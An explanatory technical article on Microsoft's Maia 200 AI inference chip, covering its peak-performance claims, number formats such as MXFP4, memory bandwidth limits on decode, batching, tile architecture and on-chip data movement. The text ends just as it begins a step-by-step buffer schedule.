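# Microsoft's Maia 200 AI inference chip

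## What Microsoft announced and what a reader needs to know first

Maia 200 is a chip that Microsoft designed to run trained AI models in its own data centers. Like Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, it is an accelerator, meaning a chip specialized for the arithmetic of AI models. Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's executive vice president for cloud and AI, announced it on 26 January 2026 in Microsoft's *Maia 200*. Microsoft had launched its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023. *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) presented Maia 200's successor, Maia 300, on 12 October 2026.

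The chip is for inference, which Microsoft (2026) defines as "the production deployment of AI models in applications". This means running a trained model each time someone sends it a request. Training is an occasional expense, whereas inference costs money for as long as people use the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s next-gen Maia 200 chip promises massive performance boost for AI workloads* (2026).

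Guthrie's main claims were these:

- Each chip performs more than 10 petaFLOPS in a 4-bit number format, FP4, and more than 5 petaFLOPS in an 8-bit format, FP8. One petaFLOPS is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second.
- It does so within a thermal design power (TDP) of 750 watts, the heat that its cooling must be able to remove.
- Its FP4 performance is three times that of Amazon's Trainium3, and its FP8 performance is above that of Google's TPU v7. Guthrie called it the most performant in-house chip of any hyperscaler, the trade's word for companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale.
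- It gives 30% better performance per dollar (useful output divided by the full cost of producing it) than the latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet, which Guthrie did not name.
- It was already live near Des Moines, Iowa, and would serve several models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

An engineer can check the peak figures against the chip's design, but the 30% figure depends on prices and workloads that only Microsoft knows. A petaFLOPS figure is a poor guide to how fast a chip answers a question, because the arithmetic circuits spend much of the response time waiting for data.

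### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model consists mostly of weights, often many billions of numbers fixed during training. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a primer from the Belgian research institute imec, uses a line by Poe as an example. After "Once upon a midnight", the model should give "dreary" a high probability.

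Without stored results, this loop would reprocess the entire text for each new token. To avoid that, the accelerator stores two sets of intermediate results for every earlier token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. The model uses the keys to calculate how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and the values contain the information it takes from each earlier token.

Inference therefore has two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, fills the KV cache and produces the first token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, reading the cache and adding an entry to it for each. Prefill processes many tokens in parallel, as training does, but decode can't because each token depends on the one before. The phases differ enough that operators often run them on different servers, according to *Challenges and Research Directions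 for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a survey by two Google researchers (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

A user notices the phases as a pause before the answer starts and then the pace at which it appears. Microsoft sets targets for both. *Maia 200* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026), the engineers' technical paper on the chip, gives typical figures of 300 to 4,000 milliseconds to the first token and 20 to 30 milliseconds for each later one. The first range is wide partly because prompts can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The second range means each user receives 33 to 50 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer takes 10 to 15 seconds once it has begun.

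### Number formats

The number format used for a model's weights affects both the speed of the arithmetic and the amount of data to move. BF16 uses 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, FP8 one byte and FP4 half a byte, so a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 GB in BF16, 70 GB in FP8 and 35 GB in FP4. On Maia 200, FP4 arithmetic also runs at twice the rate of FP8 and eight times that of BF16, according to *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026), an engineering post Microsoft published on the day of the announcement.

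The drawback is lower precision, because four bits allow only sixteen patterns. In the most common FP4 layout, the available magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To make this coarse scale usable, the hardware attaches a shared scaling factor to each small group of numbers, so one group can represent values near a thousandth and another values near ten. Maia 200 supports an industry standard for this scaling, which uses groups of 32 numbers. The standard's 4-bit version is called MXFP4.

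Dighe and Levin write that formats such as FP4 can keep models accurate in inference, though the conversion takes some care. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of 10% between standard MXFP4 and NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format, and describes two modifications that shrink the gap to under 1%. The 10-petaFLOPS figure therefore applies only to models that have been converted to four bits and remain accurate. For other models, the relevant figure is 5 petaFLOPS, or about 1.3 petaFLOPS for work that needs BF16.

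### HBM and SRAM

Maia 200 has two main kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Maia 200 has six stacks, which together hold 216 GB and can send data to the processor at 7 terabytes per second (TB/s), a rate called bandwidth. SRAM is smaller, faster memory on the processor chip itself, and Maia 200 has 272 MB of it.

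HBM holds roughly 800 times as much as the SRAM. A 70 GB model is more than 250 times the size of the SRAM, so its weights have to stay in HBM and move to the processor whenever they are needed for a calculation. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid this transfer by building very large chips full of SRAM, but, as Ma and Patterson recount, language models soon outgrew the chips and both companies had to add external memory.

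Moving data between the chip and its memory also takes energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those values come from an older generation of chips, and HBM uses less energy than ordinary memory, so the ratio matters more here than the exact numbers. The gap in speed is not closing either. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

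### The limit that memory sets on decode

To produce one token in decode, the accelerator must read every weight that the token uses, plus the KV cache of the conversation. It cannot finish the token before that data has arrived. This gives a simple upper bound for a single request:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

One Maia 200 running the 70-billion-weight model in FP8 must read 70 GB of weights for each token, not counting the cache. At 7 TB/s that takes 10 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most 100 tokens per second for one user, however many petaFLOPS it has. FP4 halves the data to be read and doubles the limit to 200 tokens per second.

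Several techniques loosen the bound but don't remove it. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which route each token through only some of their weights. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion of them for any one token, so the chip has to read only those. An operator can also split a model across several chips and add up their bandwidths, but the chips then have to exchange partial results at every layer. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of theoretical limits by Nvidia's research arm, found that each exchange must take about a microsecond or the extra bandwidth is wasted. Other methods draft several tokens and verify them in one pass through the weights, to get more than one token from each reading.

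The KV cache adds to the data that must be read for each new token. Its size in bytes is 2 (for keys and values) × the number of layers × the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the lookup) × the numbers stored per head × the tokens so far × the bytes per number. Patel and Singh calculate that for Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3, with two bytes per number, the cache takes 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. At the longer length, each new token in the FP8 example requires reading 113 GB instead of 70 GB, which lowers the bound from 100 tokens per second to about 62.

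### Batching

Reading 70 GB to produce a single token is wasteful, and operators avoid it by serving many requests together. In each step the accelerator reads the weights once, applies them to every request in the batch, and produces one token for each. The caches get no such discount. Every conversation has its own, and the accelerator must read them all. Davies and colleagues write the time that memory needs for one step as

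time per step = (weights + all KV caches) ÷ memory bandwidth

Suppose that each conversation has a cache of 1 GB, which is about 3,000 tokens for the Llama model. The same chip and the same 70 GB of weights then give these ceilings:

| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 10 ms | 99 | 99 |
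| 30 | 100 GB | 14 ms | 70 | 2,100 |
| 70 | 140 GB | 20 ms | 50 | 3,500 |
| 140 | 210 GB | 30 ms | 33 | 4,700 |

Batching 140 requests instead of serving one cuts each user's speed to a third but multiplies the chip's total output by 47. Since the chip costs about the same to own and run either way, batching makes inference affordable. The last two rows happen to match Microsoft's targets of 20 and 30 milliseconds. At 140 requests the memory is nearly full, and reading all 216 GB once takes 31 milliseconds, so the chip runs out of memory at about the same batch size at which it reaches the slower target.

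Long conversations raise the cost per token because fewer requests fit in memory at once. If each request needs a 20 GB cache, or about 60,000 tokens, only seven fit. Each user still gets 33 tokens per second, but the chip's total output falls from 4,700 tokens per second to about 230. The cost per token therefore depends heavily on conversation length and on how fast each user's answer must come. The table's figures are upper limits, because a real system also loses time to software, imperfect use of the memory and communication between chips.

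### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether memory or arithmetic sets the pace depends on a ratio, the arithmetic intensity: the number of arithmetic operations that a piece of work performs for each byte it moves from memory. Engineers combine it with the two limits of the chip in what they call the roofline model:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

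On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a line that slopes upward and then runs flat, like the edge of a roof. The corner is called the ridge point, though ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from a supercomputing course, calls it "machine balance". Work to the left of the corner is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up, and work to the right is compute-bound. The corner is at peak speed divided by bandwidth, which is about 714 operations per byte for 5 petaFLOPS and 7 TB/s. Xu and colleagues put it at 674 for FP8 and 169 for BF16 on the chip they tested, which had slightly fewer compute units switched on.

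Decode for a single user has a very low arithmetic intensity. In FP8, each weight takes up one byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, which gives an intensity of 2 operations per byte. At 7 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the chip can reach 14 teraFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second), about 0.3% of its FP8 peak.

A larger batch raises the intensity because each weight is used in more operations each time it is read. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers then at Google DeepMind, derives the rule of thumb that multiplication by the weights becomes compute-bound once a batch holds about 240 tokens on one of Google's TPUs, or about 300 on Nvidia's H100. The same calculation for Maia 200 in FP8 gives 337, half of the 674, because each one-byte weight is used in two operations per token. But the rule covers only the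 weights. With cache readings included, the batch of 140 in the table has an intensity of roughly 93, far short of the corner. Davies and colleagues obtained similar values for large models with 32 requests in the batch: 42 for Llama 3 with 405 billion weights and 90 for DeepSeek-V3.

Prefill, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic when the prompt is long. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the chip uses each weight for 10,000 tokens every time it reads that weight from memory. The 70-billion-weight model then needs about 1.4 quadrillion operations, not counting the comparison of tokens with each other. At 5 petaFLOPS that takes 0.28 seconds, which is just inside the strictest of Microsoft's first-token targets, but only if the chip runs at its peak throughout.

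The petaFLOPS in Guthrie's announcement mainly affect the wait before an answer starts. The 7 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which drew less attention, determines how fast the answer is then generated (the decode stage) and much of the cost. Researchers at rival companies agree about this bottleneck. Ma and Patterson at Google warn that high FLOPS on a giant chip don't guarantee high decode performance, Davies and colleagues at Nvidia build their whole model around bandwidth, and Dighe and Levin at Microsoft write that data movement often limits inference more than peak arithmetic does.

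### Where the evidence comes from

Microsoft produced most of the public evidence about Maia 200. Its engineers wrote the design documents, chiefly the post by Dighe and Levin and the August 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues. The paper also contains Microsoft's own measurements of the chip, which Xu and colleagues deliberately did not compare with results from competing chips. Readers can use specification sheets for that comparison, but each manufacturer writes its own and lists peak figures. The statements about cost rest on Microsoft's internal data.

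There is somewhat more outside evidence on the remaining questions. Microsoft offered developers, start-ups and academics a preview of its programming tools, so people outside the company can judge how hard it is to move software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Maia. Microsoft and the press have both reported where the chip runs. They have also documented the Maia programme since 2023, so readers can compare earlier promises with later events. Market data on Nvidia and its rivals come largely from other companies and analysts. One analyst, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE on the day of the launch that the specifications looked like a real improvement on Amazon's and Google's chips, but that customer adoption would decide the chip's success.

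## Design documents: how the chip does its arithmetic

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. To compute each number in the result, the chip multiplies a row of numbers representing the text by a column of the model's weights, pair by pair, and adds up the products. Each pair requires one multiplication and one addition, which engineers count as two operations. Microsoft's figure of 10 petaFLOPS is the number of these operations Maia 200 could perform each second if it ran without delays. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published enough detail about the circuits for anyone to recalculate the figure.

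### The die and its package

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip in its 3-nanometer process. The chip's more than 140 billion transistors all sit on one piece of silicon, the die. Microsoft gave the die's area as 820 mm² at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That is close to the maximum of 858 mm², because a die has to fit inside the 26 by 33 millimeter field onto which lithography machines print circuits.

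Six stacks of HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM, sit beside the die and hold 36 GB each. The die and the stacks rest on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose wiring connects them. Wires on silicon can be much finer than wires on a circuit board, which leaves room for the thousands of connections that a bandwidth of 7 TB/s requires. The whole package measures 75 millimeters on each side.

Microsoft's announcement, the paper and the Hot Chips talk all give the TDP as 750 watts. A launch-day comparison table reproduced in heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists an estimate of 880 watts.

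### Inside a tile

Each tile contains three processors with different functions. The Tile Tensor Unit does the largest share of the arithmetic. It multiplies matrices and performs convolutions (an operation common in image models) but can't run general programs. In one clock cycle in FP4, it reads a 32-by-64 block from each of two matrices and produces a 32-by-32 block of results. Each of the 1,024 results takes 64 multiply-adds, for a total of 65,536 per cycle.

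The results are in 16 or 32 bits. A typical result is the sum of thousands of products, and rounding the running total to four bits after each addition would ruin it. The "FP4" in "FP4 performance" therefore refers to the format of the numbers being multiplied.

The Tile Vector Processor does the rest of the mathematics, such as turning scores into probabilities and applying the non-linear functions between a model's layers. Programmers can write ordinary C or C++ for it. It handles 256 numbers at once in formats of up to 16 bits, or 128 in FP32, a 32-bit format. This flexibility makes it slower than the tensor unit beside it. At 2 GHz (2 billion cycles per second), it reaches 3.07 teraFLOPS, compared with 262 for the tensor unit. A model with an unusual amount of non-matrix work could leave the tensor unit idle.

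The Tile Control Processor queues instructions for the other two processors and for the engines that move data. It does none of the model's mathematics. In a mixture-of-experts model, the three processors work in sequence. The tensor unit calculates a score for each expert, the vector processor uses the scores to decide where each token should go, and the control processor starts the transfers that send it there.

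One matrix in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that Xu and colleagues ran on the chip, has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns. Its 12.8 million weights form 6,272 blocks of 32 by 64. For a batch of 32 tokens in FP4, one tile would need 6,272 cycles to process them. Split among 36 tiles, the job takes about 175 cycles, or less than 0.09 microseconds at 2 GHz. Reading the same matrix from HBM takes nearly a microsecond. With a single token in the batch, 31 of the batch's 32 rows would be empty, and the multiplication would take just as long.

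### Clusters and spare tiles

The chip has four clusters, each with nine or ten tiles. Each cluster has its own shared SRAM and control processor, and another control processor coordinates the whole chip.

The count of "nine or ten" tiles per cluster is related to manufacturing flaws. A microscopic flaw can occur anywhere on a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If a single flaw meant scrapping the whole 820 mm² die, the remaining chips would be very expensive. Dighe and Levin write that the design includes redundant tiles and SRAM to improve yield, the share of dies that Microsoft can use. The chip that Xu and colleagues tested had nine tiles switched on in each cluster, 36 in all, which suggests that the die has 40 and that each cluster can work with one switched off.

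### Where the 10 petaFLOPS come from

With these numbers the peak takes two steps to calculate:

65,536 multiply-adds × 2 operations × 2 billion cycles per second = 262 teraFLOPS per tile

262.14 teraFLOPS × 36 tiles = 9,437 teraFLOPS

Microsoft advertises 10,145 teraFLOPS, about 7% more. The difference disappears if the clock runs at 2.15 GHz, since 36 tiles then give 10,145 exactly. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Xu and colleagues state only the 2 GHz of their test. The figure would also fit 40 active tiles at 1.935 GHz, but 36 tiles match the chip they tested, and 2.15 is a more natural setting. The same assumption reproduces the advertised figures for the other formats:

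| Format | Numbers per row in one cycle | Multiply-adds per cycle, one tile | 36 tiles at 2 GHz (teraFLOPS) | 36 tiles at 2.15 GHz (teraFLOPS) | Advertised (teraFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 64 | 65,536 | 9,437 | 10,145 | 10,145 |
| FP8 | 32 | 32,768 | 4,719 | 5,072 | 5,072 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8,192 | 1,180 | 1,268 | 1,268 |

Xu and colleagues give the tested chip's FP8 peak as 4,785 teraFLOPS, which is probably a slip. Their ridge point of 674 operations per byte comes from dividing 4,719 teraFLOPS by 7 TB/s, whereas 4,785 would give 684.

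Microsoft can set clock speeds separately for the compute clusters, the on-chip network and the HBM. It can run some chips with fast compute for prefill, and others with slower compute and fast memory for decode. Microsoft would deliberately keep a chip tuned for decode below 10 petaFLOPS to save power in circuits that would mostly be waiting for data.

The second column of the table accounts for most of the difference between formats. A row of 64 FP4 numbers fills 32 bytes, and so does a row of 32 FP8 numbers. The tensor unit takes in the same amount of data per cycle in both formats, but FP8 runs at half the speed of FP4 because each number takes twice the space.

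BF16 runs at an eighth of the FP4 rate, although by that logic it should run at a quarter. A likely reason is the size of the multipliers. The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits in each. BF16 has eight significant binary digits and the more precise kind of FP8 has four, so a BF16 multiplication needs about four times the circuitry. The tensor unit does exactly a quarter as many BF16 multiplications per cycle as FP8 ones. Microsoft could have added more multipliers for BF16, but they would have taken up space on a die that was already near the maximum size.

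The tensor unit also accepts a 6-bit format, FP6. FP6 operations run at the same speed as FP8 operations but use less energy, because the unit switches off unused circuitry.

NAND Research's *Research Note*, which followed the January announcement, estimated a quite different layout, with 96 cores, about 88 of them usable, running at 3.1 GHz. To reach 10,145 teraFLOPS, each usable core would have to perform about 18,600 multiply-adds per cycle, but the unit that Xu and colleagues describe performs 65,536. Their figures of 36 to 40 tiles at about 2 GHz should replace the earlier estimate.

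NAND Research also attributed the 1.27 petaFLOPS of BF16 performance to the vector units. All 36 vector processors together reach only about 0.11 petaFLOPS, so the 1.27 petaFLOPS must come from the tensor units.

### How 32 numbers share a scale

FP4's magnitudes run only from 0 to 6, which is why each group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor. Under the MX standard of the Open Compute Project, the industry group whose rules Maia 200 follows, the factor is always a power of two. (NAND Research's remark that Microsoft has abandoned its "MX" formats refers to MX6 and MX9, which were Microsoft's own.)

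Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, a study from the chipmaker AMD, set out the standard rule for choosing the factor. Software finds the largest magnitude in the group, rounds it down to a power of two, and divides by four. Suppose the largest of 32 weights is 0.70. Rounding down gives 0.5, and the scale is 0.125. Four of the weights might then fare as follows:

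| Original weight | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest FP4 value | Value after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| −0.11 | −0.88 | −1 | −0.125 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

A group of 32 four-bit weights and their shared 8-bit scale takes up 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 37 GB, compared with 35 GB without the scales.

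This method works poorly when one value in a group is much larger than the rest. If one of the other 28 weights were 12, the scale would rise to 2, the 0.70 would come back as 1.0, and the other three weights in the table would become zero. In practice, *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* found that 20% of activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates from the text, became zero with groups of 32, and 13% with groups of 16.

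Scaling can also distort large values. The standard rule always scales a group so that its largest member falls between 4 and 8, but anything above 6 becomes 6, so a value scaled to 7.6 shrinks by 21%. Frumkin and colleagues propose doubling the scale whenever the largest member would be 7 or above. This needs no new hardware, and it improved accuracy in 67% of the cases they tried, though by only 0.12 percentage points on average.

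Power-of-two scales need little circuitry because the tensor unit can multiply the FP4 numbers in two groups, add the products, and then apply both groups' scales to the sum by adding exponents instead of multiplying. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and scales that can take values between the powers of two, which preserves the original numbers more accurately. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4*, a paper from Meta, estimates that the finer scales make a matrix unit 12.6% larger, while going from groups of 32 to groups of 16 adds only 2%.

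### What FP4 costs in accuracy

Models lose little accuracy when converted to 8-bit formats. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights kept 99.6% of its average score on four benchmarks when converted to FP8. In the 4-bit format MXFP4, it kept 87.8% with plain rounding and 93.3% with the best conversion method tested. In NVFP4, another 4-bit format, it kept up to 96.1%. Larger models lost less, and in the best cases both 4-bit formats kept 98 to 99% of the original accuracy.

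Large models can still lose accuracy, however. DeepSeek-R1 has hundreds of billions of weights, and in the Meta study plain MXFP4 cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 83.2% to 72.5%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed. Llama 8B lost heavily on both. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a Llama 8B model scored 3.8 points lower on GSM8K in NVFP4 than in BF16, but only 1.3 points lower on a knowledge test. It concludes that a small loss on one knowledge benchmark isn't enough to approve a 4-bit model for mathematics or code. An operator has to test each model on the work it will do.

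The Meta researchers' software fixes brought DeepSeek-R1 back to about 82% on MMLU-Pro. Maia 200 might not get the full benefit, because they measured these results with groups of 16 on Nvidia hardware, and the format that Xu and colleagues describe has groups of 32. Frumkin and colleagues kept the groups of 32, which makes their study a better guide to Maia. They tested six models of up to 8 billion weights and gained about 3 percentage points by combining several techniques. One of these, called rotation, mixes the numbers in a group before rounding so that no single one dominates. MXFP4 then beat NVFP4 on two of the six models. Their best results for the instruction-tuned Llama 8B were:

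| Format | GSM8K (mathematics) | WinoGrande (language) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.4% | 78.1% | 80.1% |
| NVFP4 | 82.7% | 75.6% | 79.3% |
| MXFP4 | 79.6% | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| 4-bit weights (MXFP4), 6-bit activations | 85.7% | 78.3% | 80.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to Maia 200. Weights are fixed, so engineers can spend hours finding the best way to round them, but activations are new with every request, and a few can be 100 times larger than the average. If the activations keep more bits, the loss disappears. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, found a similar effect with NVFP4 weights. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and by 0.07 with 8-bit ones.

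Maia 200's tensor unit can multiply FP8 activations by FP4 weights directly, according to Dighe and Levin. They give no speed for this mode, but it is probably limited to the FP8 rate of 5 petaFLOPS, because FP8 activations take up twice as much space as FP4 ones on their way into the unit. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have a similar restriction. They reach FP4 speed only when both inputs have four bits, according to *K2-Horizon*.

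The lower rate would rarely matter in decode, because memory limits the speed there and each weight still takes up only 4.25 bits. A long prefill would take up to twice as long as in pure FP4. Many operators may accept the slower prefill to keep a model accurate, and their chips would then run at half the advertised 10 petaFLOPS.

Developers can also prepare a model for four bits by rounding its weights during training, so that it learns to work with the rounded values. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey, reports that the leading open-weight mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026 mostly protect their 4-bit weights this way. *Inference for Reasoning Models* notes that OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in MXFP4.

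Other developers change the model's architecture. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean and English model designed to produce fewer extreme activations. The model kept 99.0% of its FP8 accuracy across eleven tasks when only its experts were in NVFP4.

Microsoft is well placed to benefit from such methods because it runs a limited number of very large models and can tune each one. FP4 may still be the exception. Xu and colleagues ran their matrix benchmarks in BF16 and FP8, which they call "the most relevant formats today".

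### What the design gives up

The trade-off is lower BF16 speed. The 10,000-token prompt from the previous section would need at least 1.1 seconds of arithmetic in BF16, four times as long as in FP8. NAND Research warns that customers who need BF16 for quality may have to use more expensive GPUs.

Coarse number formats cause more trouble in training than in inference. Each training step makes a small correction to every weight, often so small compared with the weight that a coarse format would round it away. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which covers a widely used Nvidia training library, describes the conventional remedy of keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32, a second copy in BF16, and a third in FP8 or FP4 for the multiplications. With FP8, this takes seven bytes per weight, so a 70-billion-weight model would need 490 GB for its weights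 alone, more than two Maia 200 chips can hold. For inference in MXFP4, the model's weights fit on one chip with 179 GB to spare.

The multiplications themselves can use less precise formats than BF16. The developers of A.X K2 trained their model in FP8, and Maia 200's 5 petaFLOPS would be the relevant figure for such training. Training in FP4 is less proven. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) came within 0.838% of the BF16 training loss (the measure of a model's prediction error), but with a model of only 3 billion weights.

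Maia 200 could therefore do some training, though it would be an odd choice. Its BF16 rate is a quarter of its FP8 rate, whereas on Google's TPU v7 the ratio is one half, according to the table that heise online reproduced. Microsoft also economized on the network because inference, Dighe and Levin write, needs only moderate synchronization between chips, without the extreme all-to-all traffic of training.

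## Design documents: how data moves inside the chip

At 2 GHz, the tensor unit in one tile takes in about 2 TB/s from each of the two matrices it multiplies. The 36 active tiles of the chip that Xu and colleagues tested could together take in about 147 TB/s, but HBM delivers only 7 TB/s. To keep the tensor units busy, the chip has to use each byte from HBM about 21 times on average. The next bytes also have to arrive before the units finish with the current ones.

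Xu and colleagues call Microsoft's solution software-defined locally accessed dataflow, or SDLA. "Software-defined" means programs explicitly schedule data copies, using instructions separate from those for arithmetic. "Locally accessed" means a compute unit reads only the memory near it, so data stored elsewhere has to be copied there first. "Dataflow" means an operation starts when its inputs are ready.

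### Four ways to supply a processor with data

Xu and colleagues classify SDLA with a scheme modeled on Michael Flynn's 1972 classification, which sorted computers by how many streams of instructions and data they handle. Their scheme sorts designs by whether a compute unit can reach all of the memory or only its own part, and by whether the compute instructions fetch the data themselves or separate instructions do.

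| | Compute instructions fetch the data | Separate instructions move the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Global access** | Ordinary multicore CPUs | CPUs with an added copy engine, such as Intel's Data Streaming Accelerator |
| **Local access** | GPUs, Cerebras's wafer-sized chips | Maia 200, AMD's XDNA, SambaNova's chips |

A program on an ordinary CPU can read a number from any address, and the hardware locates it. A copy engine handles large transfers for the CPU, but the system still has a single shared memory. On a GPU, the threads that do the arithmetic traditionally also load data into small nearby memories. On Maia 200, the tensor unit only multiplies data that other circuits have placed in memory it can access.

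Real chips don't fit neatly into these columns. *LLaMCAT*, a 2025 study of caches for language models, describes both GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910 as having software-managed memory inside each core and a shared, hardware-managed cache outside it. Nvidia has also added copy engines to its GPUs, which makes them more like the designs in the right-hand column.

More chips belong in Maia 200's category than the table suggests. According to AWS's *NKI Programming Model*, software manages every memory available to a NeuronCore, the compute core of Amazon's accelerators, and there is no hardware cache. Xu and colleagues themselves write that industry adoption of such designs is growing.

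### Two levels of SRAM

The 272 MB of SRAM sits between the 216 GB of HBM and the compute units. Each of the four clusters has a block of SRAM that all its tiles can use, and each tile also has its own. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported that 192 MB is at cluster level and 80 MB is at tile level, based on a paper Microsoft presented at the 2026 ISSCC chip conference. That is 48 MB for each cluster and about 2 MB for each tile.

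The tile figure conflicts with the August paper. Xu and colleagues describe tiles that each have 3 MiB just for the numbers the tensor unit multiplies, which comes to 113 MB over 36 tiles. The 80 MB may leave out some memory built into the tensor units.

The designers sized these memories with Little's law, a rule from queueing theory. Under this law, the data a memory must hold equals the rate at which data passes through it times the time each piece spends there. Xu and colleagues write that the tile's memories hold enough work for more than 700 cycles. Half of 3 MiB would last the tensor unit 768 cycles, or 0.38 microseconds, so the figure fits a design in which one half feeds the unit while the other half fills.

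In Dighe and Levin's examples, cluster SRAM can hold data that its tiles use often, or pass results from one kernel to the next. Tile SRAM can hold partial results of a matrix multiplication, or the keys and values needed for attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with each other. Keeping attention's intermediate results on the chip saves a lot of traffic. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the full table of comparisons has 100 million entries, or 200 MB at two bytes each, and the model needs a separate table for every attention head in every layer. A kernel can avoid storing the full table by calculating a small part at a time, using it and discarding it.

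According to *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024), Maia 100 had about 500 MB of SRAM on a die of the same size, but its HBM delivered only 1.8 TB/s. Maia 200 has little more than half the SRAM and almost four times the HBM bandwidth, so Microsoft was evidently not aiming for more SRAM. Xu and colleagues put memory at less than 20% of the chip's area.

Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 The Inference Efficiency Frontier Infographic* (2026) lists an SRAM bandwidth of 80 TB/s, eleven times that of HBM. It does not give separate figures for the two levels of SRAM. Since the tensor units alone can take in 147 TB/s, 80 TB/s may be the bandwidth of the cluster level.

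### Copy engines and on-chip networks

Dozens of direct memory access (DMA) engines move the data. A DMA engine copies a block from one memory to another while the processors do other work. Tile engines copy between tile SRAM and cluster SRAM. Cluster engines copy between cluster SRAM and HBM, or from one cluster to another. Network engines exchange data with other chips.

These engines can also copy data spread across memory in a regular pattern. Suppose the 3,584-by-3,584 matrix from the previous section is stored row by row in FP4, and a tile needs a block of 32 rows and 64 columns. The engine has to read 32 bytes from each of the 32 rows, starting each read 1,792 bytes after the start of the previous one. A single instruction can describe the whole pattern, and the engines handle patterns of up to four dimensions.

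Each tile's engine also contains a reshaper, which transposes matrices and converts number formats as the data passes through. Weights can therefore be stored in HBM in a 4-bit format and converted to a wider one on arrival, so each weight takes only four bits to transfer from HBM. The reshaper can also restore the zeros in a sparse matrix stored with only 4 or 8 of every 16 numbers.

Data travels over a network that spans the chip. Control messages, such as the signal that a copy has finished, use a separate network. Without it, a message of a few bytes could get stuck behind a transfer of several megabytes, and the unit waiting for the message would sit idle. Software can also give some data transfers priority over others.

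All four clusters often need the same data. If each fetched its own copy, HBM would deliver the data four times, and its 7 TB/s of bandwidth would supply only 1.75 TB/s of distinct data. The network can instead read the data once and broadcast it to every cluster. Inside a cluster, tiles can read and write each other's SRAM directly, which keeps that traffic off the chip-wide network.

### One matrix multiplication, step by step

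For the same matrix and a batch of 32 tokens, the weights fill 6.4 MB in FP4, while the activations fill only 57 KB. According to ServeTheHome, Microsoft showed at Hot Chips how the chip handles such a job. Each tile gets an equal share of the weights from HBM and gathers activations over the chip-wide network, and the output stays in tile SRAM.

Semaphores synchronize the engines. Each is a hardware counter that holds an instruction back until it reaches a set value. Every instruction for a copy engine or compute unit specifies up to two semaphores to wait for, the operation itself, and up to two semaphores to signal afterwards. Xu and Ramakrishnan explained that on Maia 100, an instruction waits until its input is ready and there is room for its output. After it runs, it signals that the output is ready and that the space its input occupied is free.

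In a simple schedule, the tile sets aside two buffers for weights, A and B. Each has one semaphore for "full" and one for "empty":

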